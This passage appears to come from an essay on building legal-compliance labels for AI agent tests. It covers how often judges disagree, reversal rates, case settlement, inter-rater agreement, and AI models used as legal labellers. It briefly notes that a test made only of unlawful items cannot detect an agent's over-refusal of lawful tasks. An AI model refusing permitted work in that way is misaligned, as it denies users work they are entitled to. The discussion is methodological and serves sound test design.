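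The minimum disagreement implied by two judges' approval rates is most reliable when those rates are very different. The judge who was generally the most lenient on a panel voted more strictly than the one who was generally the strictest in only 4% of the divided cases in São Paulo and 1% in the US. When two judges have similar rates, the minimum is close to zero, so almost nothing can be inferred from it. The São Paulo judges Castro and Coelho sat together in 59 cases. Coelho was stricter in 14% of them and Castro in 3%. Their approval rates would imply at least 11% disagreement, but they actually disagreed in 17%.

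Sigstad also checked whether the tests economists normally use could detect differences in how judges ranked cases if each case had only one judge. He deleted the case identifiers, treated each vote as a separate case with its own judge, and ran the tests. None gave solid grounds for concluding that the judges ranked cases differently. One version did reject the hypothesis that they ranked cases the same way, but it relies on an additional assumption that fails in these courts. So if the data in a study of single-judge records pass such a test, that is weak evidence that the judges agree about which cases are strong.

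According to the summary from BI Norwegian Business School, researchers who compare defendants sent to strict and lenient judges, for example to learn how prison affects people, can mostly keep their methods because the breaks tend to cancel out in the averages. But breaks in either direction add to a count of disagreements, since each is one more case that two judges would decide differently.

Dissent aversion also distorts panel votes in Brazil. In ordinary São Paulo appeals, the court randomly assigns each case to one judge, who writes a preliminary opinion and votes first. Two colleagues then vote. Sigstad applied Fischman's lower bound to the first votes, which colleagues barely influence, and found that two judges voting independently would disagree in at least 7% of cases. When they sat on the same panel, they disagreed in only 0.6%. This gap is about the strongest evidence available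 that panel judges go along with decisions they would not have made themselves, even though Sigstad never observed two independent decisions in the same case.

The pressure to agree on panels also complicates Sigstad's own results. The share of disagreements that break the usual order, rather than follow it, is the same for judges sitting alone as for panels only if this pressure suppresses both kinds of disagreement in the same proportion. If judges give way more readily when their position is unusual for them, the panel results understate how often judges rank cases differently.

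### Easy cases on appeal

Many judges claim that only about 10% of cases are hard. Economic models of litigation predict nearly the opposite, because the parties should settle easy cases and leave only hard ones for the courts. In a later article, Fischman adapted the method to this dispute by replacing "indeterminate" with "hard" and "error" with "clear error". The adapted method assumes only that reasonable judges should not disagree in an easy case, so if they do, at least one of them has made a clear error.

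This version suits a tester better than the original. It leaves open whether a hard case has a right answer, so nobody has to decide between Hart and Dworkin before using the results. A hard case in this sense is also similar to a contested item, except that the disagreement is between reasonable judges instead of competent lawyers.

The results differed greatly between courts. Asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit showed widespread disagreement, which implies many hard cases, many clear errors, or both. The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to government agencies. Its judges' votes in labour and environmental cases were consistent with 90% of cases being easy and 1% of decisions being clear errors.

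The D.C. figures are one combination that fits the votes, but others also fit, including some with more hard cases and fewer errors. The figures do show that the judges' own estimate of 10% is possible in at least one busy appeals court. In the Ninth Circuit's asylum appeals, the share of hard cases can be low only if the rate of clear errors is high. A tester should therefore not apply the rate of contested items from one area of law to another.

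### Which cases are open

None of these calculations identifies a particular case as open or wrongly decided. Suppose a tester used the 2,593 New York decisions as labels. If every claim has a right answer, at least 20% of the labels (more than 500) are wrong, but the approval rates don't show which ones. The curve would look the same if the open cases and the settled ones were exchanged.

Knowing who decided a case helps a little. A refusal from the judge who approved 2% of claims is almost no evidence about the claim, because that judge refused nearly everything, but a refusal from the judge who approved 89% is much better evidence. If the judges all ranked claims alike, every judge who approved fewer claims would have refused that one too, and every judge would have approved a claim that the strictest one approved. A tester who has to build labels from single-judge rulings could give more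 weight to rulings that go against the judge's usual tendency.

Judges don't all rank cases in exactly the same order, so such rulings are still not proof. In 26% of the divided São Paulo cases, the most lenient judge voted for the prosecution while at least one colleague voted for the defendant. The figure for the US Supreme Court was 7%.

Even a result that every judge would reach might be legally wrong. Fischman notes that a researcher can assume that whatever nearly all judges would decide is correct. Hart's followers could defend this assumption, since they think law depends on what officials accept, but Dworkin's could reject it. A tester whose labels are meant to predict court decisions doesn't need it.

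Fischman also suggests combining the records with a survey like Partridge and Eldridge's, using a sample of the same cases. The overlap between the judges' answers would supply the missing x in the formula, but its accuracy would depend on how closely decisions on paper match real ones. The survey would also show which of the sampled cases divide the judges. A tester can do the same with legality labels by getting independent answers from several lawyers on a random sample of items. For each item outside the sample, the tester would still have only one lawyer's answer, just as a court record has only one judge's decision.

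## What reversals and litigated cases can and cannot show

An appeal puts the same case before a second set of judges, but the reversal rate doesn't show how often the first judges were wrong. If higher courts overturn about 10% of the decisions they review, a tester who copies labels from court judgments cannot assume that about 10% of the labels are wrong. That would follow only if appealed judgments were a random sample of all judgments and higher courts overturned every wrong judgment and no right ones, and neither condition holds.

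### Reversal rates in two kinds of court

A reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a higher court overturns. U.S. Courts' official *Table B-5* puts the rate for the federal courts of appeals at 7.9% in the year to 30 September 2025. The rate was 11.5% in ordinary private lawsuits, 7.5% in criminal cases and 4.3% in bankruptcy. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* puts the Supreme Court's rate at 74.6% in the term that began in October 2024 (47 reversals and 16 affirmances), and its average since 2007 at 71.4%.

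The gap comes mostly from which cases each court hears. Anyone who loses in a federal trial court can appeal the final decision, and the appeals court must decide the appeal, however weak it is. The Supreme Court picks its cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026), parties filed 3,856 cases with the Supreme Court in the 2024 term, and the justices heard argument in 73. Cases involving apparent conflicts between lower courts often make up around 70% of its docket.

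When appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court has to reject at least one answer. But it could take a case from either side, so a reversal rate far above 50% suggests that the justices tend to pick decisions they already doubt. The Texas Supreme Court, which also chooses most of its cases, reversed in 72.3% of those it heard and decided in 2024–25, according to The Texas Lawbook. Appeals courts decided 24,318 appeals on the merits in the year to September 2025, and 47 reversals would be about 0.2% of that, so the high reversal rates don't mean that appeals courts get three-quarters of their cases wrong.

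Figures for individual courts need more care. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court reversed all four cases it took from the Ninth Circuit, while Ballotpedia lists five reversals and four affirmances. Different definitions are unlikely to explain the discrepancy, so at least one count is probably wrong.

In the official table, the D.C. Circuit's reversal rate was 36.1%, against 5.6% to 14.4% in the other regional circuits, because it reversed in 153 of 176 criminal appeals. The table doesn't include reasons, but one may be the presidential pardon in January 2025 of people convicted over the attack on the Capitol. If the court threw out convictions because a pardon had ended the case, those reversals involved no finding of error. Without the D.C. criminal appeals, the national rate would be about 7.2%.

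### What counts as a reversal

Rantanen (2016), in *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions*, compared published reversal rates for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. The rates for appeals from trial courts ranged from 11% to 54%. The studies covered different years and trial courts, and they also counted reversals differently. The 54% figure, for 1997, combines full reversals (27%) with partial ones (26%). The official table for the other circuits counts partial reversals as affirmances, so its 7.9% reversal rate leaves out some decisions in which the trial judge got something wrong.

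The law firm Sterne Kessler counts 9% of the Federal Circuit's intellectual property appeals in 2025 as reversed and another 16% as "vacated and remanded", meaning that the court cancelled the decision and sent the case back. The reversal rate is therefore 9% or 25%, depending on whether vacated decisions count as reversals.

Reversal rates also depend on which decisions are counted. In the official table, 1,517 of the 3,237 decisions on private prisoners' petitions fall under "certificate of appealability", the permission that some prisoners need before they can appeal. Excluding those decisions raises the category's reversal rate from 4.7% to 8.8%. At the Supreme Court, a count limited to argued cases misses summary reversals, in which the justices overturn a decision without hearing argument. In *The Term of the Summary Reversal*, Vladeck counted eight of these by June 2026 in the term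 that began in October 2025, up from two in the whole previous term.

### One hundred judgments

Suppose a court issues 100 judgments. The losing parties appeal 20 of them, and the higher court reverses 2. The reversal rate is 10%, but how many of the 100 were wrong depends on what the tester assumes about the higher court:

| Assumption about the higher court | Fewest wrong judgments | Most wrong judgments |
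|---|---|---|
| It was right in all 20 appeals | 2 | 82 |
| It was right to reverse, but may have affirmed wrong judgments | 2 | 100 |
| It may have been wrong either way | 0 | 100 |

The tempting inference gives ten wrong judgments. That number is within all three ranges, but so are 3 and 60. Although the extremes are implausible, the tester can't narrow the range without knowing something about the 80 judgments that nobody appealed.

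People who know they lost fairly have little reason to appeal, which should make errors rarer among the 80. If only one of the 80 is wrong and the higher court was right every time, the total number of wrong judgments is 3. But people also accept wrong judgments because an appeal costs too much. Somebody wrongly ordered to pay $2,000 won't spend $30,000 on lawyers to challenge it. If 12 of the 80 are wrong, the total is 14.

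The higher court can also leave an error in place because it decides that the mistake made no difference to the result, or that the losing side raised the point too late. And a reversal doesn't always mean that the lower court made a mistake. South Dakota's supreme court ruled for Wayfair because it was bound by *Quill*, and the US Supreme Court then overruled *Quill* and set that judgment aside.

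### How closely the higher court looks

Appeal judges review different parts of a decision under different standards. They usually decide questions of law de novo, meaning without giving any weight to the trial judge's answer. They leave the trial judge's findings of fact alone unless they see a clear error. For many decisions about managing a case, they use an even more lenient standard, abuse of discretion, and ask only whether a reasonable judge could have made the same choice.

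Suppose one trial judge gives a company an extra month to produce documents and another refuses the same request. An appeals court reviewing for abuse of discretion could uphold both decisions, but on de novo review it would have to choose one answer. A tester who sees only "affirmed" can't tell whether the appeals judges agreed with the ruling or only found it within the trial judge's discretion.

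One decision can involve more than one standard of review. Appeal judges review an injunction like the one Amazon won against Perplexity for abuse of discretion, but a mistake about the law counts as an abuse, so the Ninth Circuit could decide for itself (de novo) what "access" means. The part of an appeal decided de novo is useful for a legality label because it shows what the appeal judges themselves thought the law was.

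### Patent claims as a test case

Claim construction is one of the few areas of law where researchers can study many de novo reviews of the same kind of question. A patent's claims are the sentences that define what its owner can stop others from doing. Before a court can decide whether somebody infringed the patent, a judge has to settle what those sentences mean, for example whether "fastener" includes glue. In *Cybor v. FAS Technologies* (1998), the Federal Circuit held that it would review every part of the judge's interpretation de novo, even findings of fact. Trial and appeal judges were therefore answering the same question about the same words, roughly as two legality labellers do.

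The Federal Circuit often disagreed with the rulings it reviewed. In a 2005 study cited by Rantanen, Kimberly Moore, now the court's chief judge, found a reversal rate of 34.5%. The rate was 40.8% without the appeals that the court affirmed in a line or two with no opinion. Early studies often excluded these appeals because it was hard to tell which issues they had raised, and this increased the reversal rate because all of them were affirmances.

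In *Phillips v. AWH* (2005), the full Federal Circuit restated how judges should read patent claims but kept de novo review. Anderson and Menell (2012), in *From de novo Review to Informal Deference*, coded all of the court's decisions from 2000 to 2011 and found that the claim construction reversal rate dropped steeply right after *Phillips* and stayed well below its earlier level.

Anderson and Menell think the appeal judges had most likely begun to defer to trial judges without saying so. The blog Written Description (2013) sets out their reasoning. If *Phillips* had lowered the reversal rate by making the law clearer, the rate should have fallen gradually, as trial judges applied the new guidance and their decisions came up on appeal, but it fell at once. The share of claim construction appeals that the court affirmed without an opinion also rose, from 16.1% to 28.9%.

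*What Reversals and Close Cases Reveal About Claim Construction* (Krause and Auyang, 2014) is less sceptical of the court and attributes most reversals to trial judges who really had failed to follow its principles. That may be true of the reversals that remained, but it doesn't explain the sudden drop. Trial judges had written most of the decisions in those first appeals before *Phillips* was decided, so they can't have improved because of it. The reversal rate fell because something changed in the reviewing court, and a researcher who treated it as an error rate would have wrongly concluded that trial judges had suddenly improved.

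In *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), the Supreme Court told the Federal Circuit to review findings of fact in claim construction only for clear error. The Federal Circuit still reviews the meaning of the claims de novo. In *Teva and the Process of Claim Construction*, Petherbridge and Wagner expected the decision to have very modest effects.

*Fed. Circ. Patent Decisions In 2024* (Bagatell, 2025) reports that the Federal Circuit fully upheld the trial court in 57% of its decisions in 2022, 76% in 2023 and 73% in 2024. Relying on a single year could therefore mislead. These more recent figures cover all patent issues, so they don't show how often the court upheld rulings on claim construction.

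### Why clear disputes tend to settle

In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes which reach a judgment are an unusual sample of all disputes, because the parties tend to settle the clear ones. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *The Judging Game*, give a simple model of why. A plaintiff claims an amount V, and a trial would cost each side c. The plaintiff puts the chance of winning at p, and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at q. The plaintiff expects to gain pV − c from a trial, and the defendant expects to lose qV + c. If the defendant's expected loss is at least as large as the plaintiff's expected gain, some payment suits both of them. So they go to court only if

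p − q > 2c / V

Suppose a website owner claims $50,000 from a scraper, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If the case is clear and both sides think the owner has a 95% chance of winning, the owner expects to gain $37,500 from a trial and the scraper expects to lose $57,500. Any settlement between those amounts leaves both better off. If the law is unclear, the owner might put the chance at 80% and the scraper might put it at 30%. The owner then expects to gain $30,000 and the scraper expects to lose $25,000, so no settlement suits both and the case goes to court.

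In this model, cases go to trial because the two sides disagree about the odds, and there is more room for disagreement when the law is unclear. Even a close case will settle if both sides put the odds at 50–50.

Katz and Sandroni also explain why easy cases can't disappear from court. If judges saw only evenly balanced cases, studying the arguments would seldom change their minds, and they might stop studying them. Once that became known, people with weak cases would have a reason to go to court. In the full version of the model, easy cases can even be slightly more likely than hard ones to go to court. The model leaves out people who sue to get a precedent and defendants who have nothing to lose by appealing.

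Close cases are probably over-represented in court without being the majority. The official figures suggest that this effect is fairly weak on appeal. If only evenly balanced cases reached the appeals courts and judges reviewed them afresh, they would reverse about half, but they reverse only 7.9%. Deference explains part of the gap, but many of the appeals are probably weak, which fits the claim by many judges that only about 10% of cases are hard.

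### What a test built from reported cases misses

Settlement is only one of the filters between an ordinary action and a published ruling. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Trouble with Cases*, list others: most events cause no dispute, most disputes cause no lawsuit, and losing parties don't appeal most verdicts. They imagine a tobacco company that settles two dozen claims, accepts defeat in a dozen more, and appeals the one in which the smoker had ignored especially obvious warnings. People who simply obey the law never appear in the sample. Publication is another filter, since U.S. Courts' *Table B-12* classes 85.9% of appeals court decisions in the year to September 2025 as unpublished.

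Schauer and Zeckhauser worry mainly that judges will make general rules with an unusual case in front of them. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Alabama had won $500,000 over an advertisement by civil rights leaders that contained mistakes, most of them trivial. The Supreme Court reversed, and made it very hard for any public official to win a libel case. The rule also covers a newspaper that falsely accuses a mayor of stealing, which Schauer and Zeckhauser consider a much more typical libel. A tester should still apply the rule to the mayor's case, because it is binding even though it came from an unusual case. Unusual cases can therefore support accurate labels, but they are a poor guide to how often the law is unclear or how often an agent will get the law wrong.

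Some invented numbers show how much this can matter to a test based on court cases, such as *FraudBench*. Suppose an agent's choices match the labels on 99% of clear items and 60% of contested ones, and 5% of its tasks for real users are contested. Its choices would match the labels on 97% of those tasks. It would score 76% on a test drawn from reported cases, where perhaps 60% of the items are contested. Part of that drop would come from the labels, because some labels on contested items record only which side happened to win.

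A tester who used only clear convictions would get the opposite bias. The same agent would score 99%, and the test would include no doubtful cases. Every item would also be unlawful, so the test couldn't detect over-refusal. Adding acquittals as the lawful items wouldn't fix this, because prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and a jury should acquit somebody who only probably broke the law. Lawful items have to come from somewhere else, such as ordinary business conduct that nobody has challenged and a lawyer has checked.

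### How labels expire

In February 2014 the full Federal Circuit reaffirmed its rule of reviewing all of claim construction de novo, and in January 2015 the Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Teva*, as JD Supra recounts. A lawyer who stated the old rule in December 2014 would have been correct and could have cited a decision by the full court that was less than a year old, but the statement stopped being correct within weeks. The Supreme Court had already agreed to hear *Teva* by then, which was a warning that the rule might change.

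A published appeals court decision generally binds later panels in its circuit until the Supreme Court or the full appeals court overrules it, or new legislation replaces it. Legislation does this less often than courts do. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found only 65 laws between 1990 and 1998 that overruled or codified an appeals court's decision.

Conflicts between appeals courts limit where a label applies. The same report lists 106 decisions from 2025 that created or widened such a conflict and remained in place in February 2026, 29 of them on criminal law and procedure. Since it covers only topics of interest to Congress, the full number is probably higher. The Supreme Court hears around 70 cases a year, so many of these conflicts will last for years. An action can therefore be lawful in California and unlawful in Texas under the same federal statute. In a circuit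 that hasn't ruled yet, a label can only be a prediction of how the court will rule.

The answer a circuit adopts also depends partly on luck, because the first panel to publish a decision usually binds later panels. If 30% of a circuit's judges hold the less popular view and vote independently, a random panel of three will have a majority for that view about 22% of the time.

A label also needs two dates, one for the action and one for the legal research. Courts usually apply a new reading of an old statute to cases that are still open, even when the action came before the ruling, whereas a new criminal statute can't punish what somebody did before it took effect. For Perplexity's shopping assistant, with some invented details, the dated part of a label might look like this:

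| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of the action | 3 November 2025 |
| Date of the legal research | 1 December 2026 |
| Court whose precedents apply | Ninth Circuit |
| Main authority | *Amazon v. Perplexity*, August 2026 |
| Status of that authority | Preliminary ruling; different evidence could change the result |
| Other circuits | No matching decision found |
| Check again after | A final judgment, a ruling by the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court, or an amendment to the CFAA |

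Without the last entry, a tester might reuse the item in 2028 with a label from 2026. If the law had changed in between, a model that answered correctly under the new law would be marked wrong.

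## Asking lawyers and AI models for labels

Courts have ruled on very few of the actions in a typical test, so the tester has to ask somebody to label most items. Usually, a panel of several people with legal training read the same description and each record an answer. Their answers show what they believe, but are only indirect evidence of what a court would decide or what the law requires.

### Agreement and luck

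Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same answer. It overstates how well they agree when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two lawyers label 100 actions, and each calls 90 of them lawful and 10 unlawful. If they assigned those labels at random, they would both say "lawful" for about 81 actions and "unlawful" for about 1, so they would agree on about 82% by chance.

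Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of chance-corrected agreement, takes this into account:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two lawyers agree on 90 of the 100 items, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the lawyers' agreement is much less impressive than 90% suggests.

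In the counts behind the figure, both lawyers say "lawful" on 85 items and "unlawful" on 5, and they split on the other 10. Of the 10 actions the first lawyer calls unlawful, the second calls 5 lawful. A tester counting violations depends on those items. If each lawyer had called half the actions lawful, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the lawyers, so testers should publish the counts with it.

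*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) has a real example, with AI models as the labellers. Four models graded 1,139 answers to legal questions. On faithfulness, they agreed 84.3% of the time, but luck would have produced 74.7%, so the corrected figure was only 0.379. On correctness, luck would again have produced 74.7%, but the models agreed 94.2% of the time, for a corrected figure of 0.771. (These figures are Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two labellers.)

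Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can also count a small difference on a rating scale as less disagreement than a large one. It falls below zero when labellers disagree more than they would by chance. By a common convention, 0.8 is good and anything under about 0.67 is too low to rely on.

### Six experts and the EU AI Act

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) asked legal experts whether fictional AI systems complied with the European Union's AI Act. They had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, write 120 documents of the kind a company might keep to show that a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, meets one article of the Act. Their instructions steered the model towards a subtle violation in two-thirds of the documents, but they did not use those instructions as labels.

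The labels came from two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student, who all listed regulation as a specialism. Three of the six scored each document from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high) and wrote a short reason. The instructions allowed about 20 minutes per document, so the 360 scores represent roughly 120 hours of work.

Alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate but too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one who tended to score about 0.9 points low and another who tended to score 0.6 points high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers kept both, which seems right, because removing the people who disagree most will raise measured agreement on almost any panel, and nobody had shown that the low-scoring expert was wrong about the law.

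The experts disagreed most about Article 10, on data, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The standard deviation of their scores for a document averaged 0.638 points on Article 10 and 0.612 points on Article 15. Both articles use vague terms. Article 10 requires data that is "sufficiently representative", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. No court had interpreted the Act when the experts scored the documents.

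The widest split was over a credit-scoring system and Article 9, on risk management, where the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. (The paper numbers its use cases inconsistently, so the system may have been one for dispatching emergency services.) Marino and colleagues compared the AI models' scores with the experts' median, which for this document is 5. A model that answered 1 would have the largest possible error, even though one expert also answered 1.

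One document they publish in full suggests that some of the disagreement was not about the law. It describes a traffic-hazard system trained mostly on data from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports. The experts gave the system 2, 3 and 3 for compliance with Article 10. One who gave it a 3 wrote that the company's remedy was insufficient, so the system "does not fully comply". Someone who believes that should give a low probability of compliance, not a moderate one. This expert seems to have scored how fully the system complied, although the instructions were to score how likely it was to comply. Two experts can therefore give the same score and mean different things.

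The experts could also tick a box to mark a document as difficult to assess, but they rarely did. Judging by what the 2026 experiments found about felt difficulty, the box would not have reliably identified the contested documents even if the experts had used it more often.

### Narrow questions and open ones

Labellers agree more when the question is narrow. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) grades Chinese legal answers against checklists of specific errors, such as citing a statute that doesn't exist or giving the general limitation period for civil claims as two years when it is three. Three qualified legal experts reached 91.00% agreement on a sample of checklist items and 95.07% on a sample of grading decisions.

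Those percentages are raw agreement, and the paper gives no figure corrected for chance. If the experts had answered "no error" 95% of the time, chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement. The experts were also reviewing checklists that a Claude model had drafted, and people who review a draft may accept things they would not have written themselves.

A tester could split the website example in the same way, asking whether the user accepted the terms, whether the terms forbid automated collection, and whether the ban covers pages that anyone can see. Most lawyers would agree on the first two answers but might disagree on the third. Splitting the question shows where the disagreement is, though it doesn't remove it.

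*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports on three trained examiners who graded the same 15 Thai bar examination essays using the same official regulation and model answers. The examiners disagreed mainly on one question. Alpha was −0.34 on the five essays answering that question and 0.75 on the ten essays answering the other two, so the overall alpha of 0.36 doesn't show that the panel was poor.

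The trouble came from candidates who reached the right conclusion but left out the statutory exception that decides the case. The regulation doesn't say how to grade that omission. Two examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 points out of 10, and their colleague gave them 1 or 2. The average of 0.36 describes neither group of essays, so a tester should report agreement separately for different kinds of item. (With three examiners and five essays, this can't show how common the stricter view is among Thai examiners.)

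Guha's *LegalBench2*, introduced in September 2026, treats expert disagreement as part of what it measures. It covers legal work such as litigation and business transactions, where experts may reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better. Several attorneys compare pairs of responses, and researchers can build a separate leaderboard for each attorney. A model might rank first for one attorney and fourth for another, and both rankings would be valid.

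Comparing pairs is a well-established alternative to scoring against fixed criteria. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,500 judgements of each type from practising attorneys on the same 30 legal tasks, so that researchers can test which method works better. Comparisons alone can't establish whether an action is lawful. A lawyer may be sure that scraping behind a login is riskier than scraping a public page, but both could be lawful, or neither, so the panel still has to judge whether each action is lawful.

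### How well lawyers predict courts

If the label is a forecast, agreement among lawyers matters less than whether their predictions are correct. The best-known test is *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004) by Ruger, Kim and colleagues, which asked 83 legal experts to predict decisions in their own fields from the Supreme Court term that began in October 2002. The experts predicted 59% of outcomes correctly. A statistical model predicted 75% correctly without analyzing the legal arguments, using six simple facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from and what kind of party had appealed.

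The Court reverses about 70% of the decisions it reviews, so always guessing "reversed" would usually beat the experts' 59%. The experts probably gave too much weight to the details of each case and too little to this base rate. Practising appellate lawyers got over 90% right, and academics a little over half, but only about a dozen of the practising lawyers took part. Supreme Court cases are also unusually hard to predict. Lawyers presumably do better on ordinary disputes, where many answers are obvious.

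Lawyers' confidence is also a problem. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the minimum result they hoped for and estimate their chance of getting it. In 44% of the cases, the result fell short of that minimum. The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, and more experienced lawyers were no better at matching their confidence to their results. Asking some of them to list reasons why they might fail didn't help.

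These lawyers were predicting their own cases, and advocates have reasons for optimism that neutral labellers lack, so a panel may not be as overconfident. The result is still a good reason not to ask a company's own lawyers whether its terms are enforceable, and to check a panel's probabilities against real rulings once courts issue them.

### What AI models get right

AI models can label in minutes what took Marino and colleagues' experts about 120 hours. They are now quite accurate on legal questions with fixed answers. In October, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 88.56% on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard for the predecessor of Guha's benchmark. Models have more trouble finding the law than applying a text they are given. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), where agents research questions of American law, the best score in November was 55.77%.

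Marino and colleagues also had ten models score their 120 documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, scoring all but 7 documents within one point of their median. Its weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.863. o3 mini had the lowest kappa, 0.624, and scored 54.2% of the documents higher than the experts' median, so a tester who used it for labelling would have passed too many systems.

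Gemini's figure of 0.863 and the experts' alpha of 0.651 are different statistics, and the median of three scores is steadier than any one person's score, so the higher figure doesn't show that Gemini was more reliable. A fairer comparison is to leave out one expert and check whether the model or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. On a sample of 60 documents with three experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was an adequate substitute for each of the three. GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each replace two of them, and the other seven models could replace none.

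Evidence is mixed on whether AI models are good guides to the ordinary meaning of words, which matters for statutes and contracts. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) uses data from a study by Choi, which asked people and models questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Three models' answers were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points from the average human answer, and a typical person's were 21 to 23 points from it. On this measure, a model is about as good a guide to common usage as one randomly chosen person. But *Prompting from the bench* (2025) varied the wording of questions about 138 insurance scenarios, found the models' answers unstable, and urged caution in using models for legal interpretation.

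### Asking a model about a contested item

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested models on 500 questions based on federal appeals decided two to one. They asked each model each question 20 times in identical words, using settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. The answers varied on 10.6% of the questions for Claude 3.5, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

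A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. Still, a tester who asks a model the same question 20 times shouldn't use the split in its answers as a soft label, because the split doesn't seem to reflect how contested the question is. If it did, different models should give unstable answers to the same questions, but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18.

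Getting the same answer every time isn't informative either. The questions had all divided experienced judges, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on nearly 90% of them, and it agreed with the court only 53% of the time. A tester who turned 20 identical answers into a label of 1 would be claiming certainty about a case that one of three judges had decided the other way.

The quality of the arguments also affects how models decide cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups then decided the cases. The researchers assigned the writers to sides at random, so each writer should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. In the most uneven pairing, the stronger writer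 won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judging model. When large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged, the range was about 66% to 79%.

A judge should be somewhat open to argument, and a model that ignored the arguments could be bad at telling strong ones from weak ones. Suttle and Lillis make this point, and the least persuadable set-up was a small model with almost all of its reasoning turned off. But a label shouldn't depend on who drafted the item. If a tester summarizes the owner's side of a scraping dispute more skilfully than the scraper's, a model may well label the scraping "unlawful" for that reason.

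### When a model's relatives grade it

Using one AI model to label items and then testing a related model on them is circular. Models from the same developer, or trained on similar data, can make the same legal mistakes. If the labelling model wrongly labels a type of scraping as lawful, and an agent built on a related model scrapes because of the same mistake, the test records no violation.

Suppose a model labels 100 actions "lawful" or "unlawful" and gets 10 of them wrong. Two other models are also right about 90% of the actions, but their scores against these labels depend on how many of the labeller's mistakes they share. A related model that shares 8 of the mistakes differs from the labels on only 4 actions and scores 96%. An unrelated model that shares just 1 differs on 18 actions and scores 82%.

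Choosing a labeller from another company may not be enough, because models from different companies also tend to give similar answers. The three models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, but with the courts only 46% to 54%. The court's answer isn't necessarily what the law required, though, and the short summaries may have led all the models to the same answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which is not specifically about law, found that two 2026 models used as judges agreed on 90% of verdicts. When a change to the prompt made one of them switch its verdict, the other switched 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first did not.

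*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found the same gap between consistency and accuracy in grading. Three models from different developers graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models ranked the systems they graded in much the same order, but their grades matched the human experts' grades poorly. GPT-5.5's grades came closest to the experts', with a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

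Models may also make a contested item look settled. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models grade the Thai essays. On the essays that divided the examiners, 22 of the models gave scores in or near the range of the two more generous examiners' scores, and none consistently gave scores as low as the strict examiner's. A tester who asked only the models would have seen a strong consensus instead of the examiners' disagreement, and adding more models wouldn't have changed that.

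The best protection is to have people label a random sample of the items without seeing the model's answers. Imperial and colleagues did something close to this when they checked 15% of GPT-5.2's website labels by hand. But their task was to find a ban in a document, and a model's answer to that is much easier to check than its answer to a contested legal question.

### Running a panel

A panel should begin with people who know the relevant law. A contract lawyer is better than a criminal lawyer for a question about website terms, and someone who has argued such cases in court may be better still, if the Supreme Court forecasts are a guide. Five labellers are noticeably better than three at revealing disagreement. If 30% of qualified lawyers hold the less popular view, a random panel of three will be unanimous 37% of the time, and a panel of five 17%. When money is short, the larger panel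 can label just a random sample of the items.

Every lawyer and AI model should get the same facts, the same legal sources and the same precise question. The Wayfair case showed why "Is this lawful?" is too vague. Marino and colleagues let their experts consult outside material, so some of the disagreement may reflect what each expert read. If a lawyer thinks an important case is missing from the file, the tester can add it for everyone before anyone answers.

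Each person then answers alone, without seeing a proposed label, and gives a probability and a reason. Going by the study of trial lawyers, writing out reasons won't correct overconfidence, but the reasons show which question the person answered and which facts they assumed.

Discussion comes next. It might go like this for the website example, with invented answers to the question "If the owner sued, how likely is it that a federal trial judge in California would find a breach of contract?"

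| Lawyer | First answer | Reason | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | The user accepted terms that forbid automated collection | 0.55 |
| B | 0.85 | A court found a breach on similar terms in hiQ's case | 0.65 |
| C | 0.35 | The terms may not cover somebody who is logged out, as in *Meta v. Bright Data* | 0.30 |

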